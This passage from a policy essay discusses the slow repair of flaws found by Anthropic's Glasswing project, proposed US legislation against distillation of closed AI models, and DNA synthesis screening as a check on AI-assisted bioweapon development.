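Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 entries there in November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since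 September, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

VulnCheck sells security services, and its count covers only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the same numbers, accepts some of the criticism but notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes show that a well-staffed organisation can use the head start. Volunteers who maintain free software have had much less success, at least according to the ledger. Counts of flaws and fixes don't measure how many attacks the project has prevented.

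A head start can also create a risk. The ledger lists more than 30,000 findings that are not yet public, and a thief who obtained the details would have a large stock of possible attacks. Anthropic must also decide who counts as a defender, and the companies it chooses gain an advantage over their competitors. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme to form a single one with three levels of access for vetted teams. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts welcomed faster discovery but still saw repair as the bottleneck. Funding maintainers would probably now help more than another scan.

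### Making distillation harder

Distillation from closed models shortens the buffer. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models using false identities and hundreds of disposable or resold accounts. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill announced in October 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing such campaigns by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on.

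If distillation cuts a follower's lag from about 11 months to six, stopping it completely would nearly double the time before followers catch up. Voluntary standards would achieve only part of this increase, and nobody can yet measure how much.

An older, tougher House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of attackers, put them on the export blacklist and allow the president to impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April.

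Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but thinks its definition depends too much on violations of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that the company can change at any time, and they often prohibit harmless research. The government might also name attackers based on claims from AI companies, which compete with the accused. Maldonado wants a published summary of the evidence against each named attacker, and legal protection for academic research, open-source work and security testing. IAPS would strengthen the bill in other ways, such as by letting agencies share information about attacks.

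### Screening at physical bottlenecks

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens, check who the customer is and refuse a suspicious request. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. Pilz and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend it, although they disagree about much else. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also included rules on screening.

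Screening addresses the right part of the problem, because in the 2025 laboratory trial the physical work seemed to hold novices back more than missing knowledge did. But its effect is hard to measure, since a refused order doesn't show what the customer would have done. A determined customer could find a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Software that looks for known sequences may also miss a new design. Legitimate researchers mostly face delay and paperwork, a small burden compared with losing access to a model.

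*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of prevention, along with controls on biological data and specialised AI tools, and plans separately for detecting and responding to an outbreak. Hacking has no comparable physical step at which a supplier could refuse an order, so defenders depend on how quickly people write and install patches.
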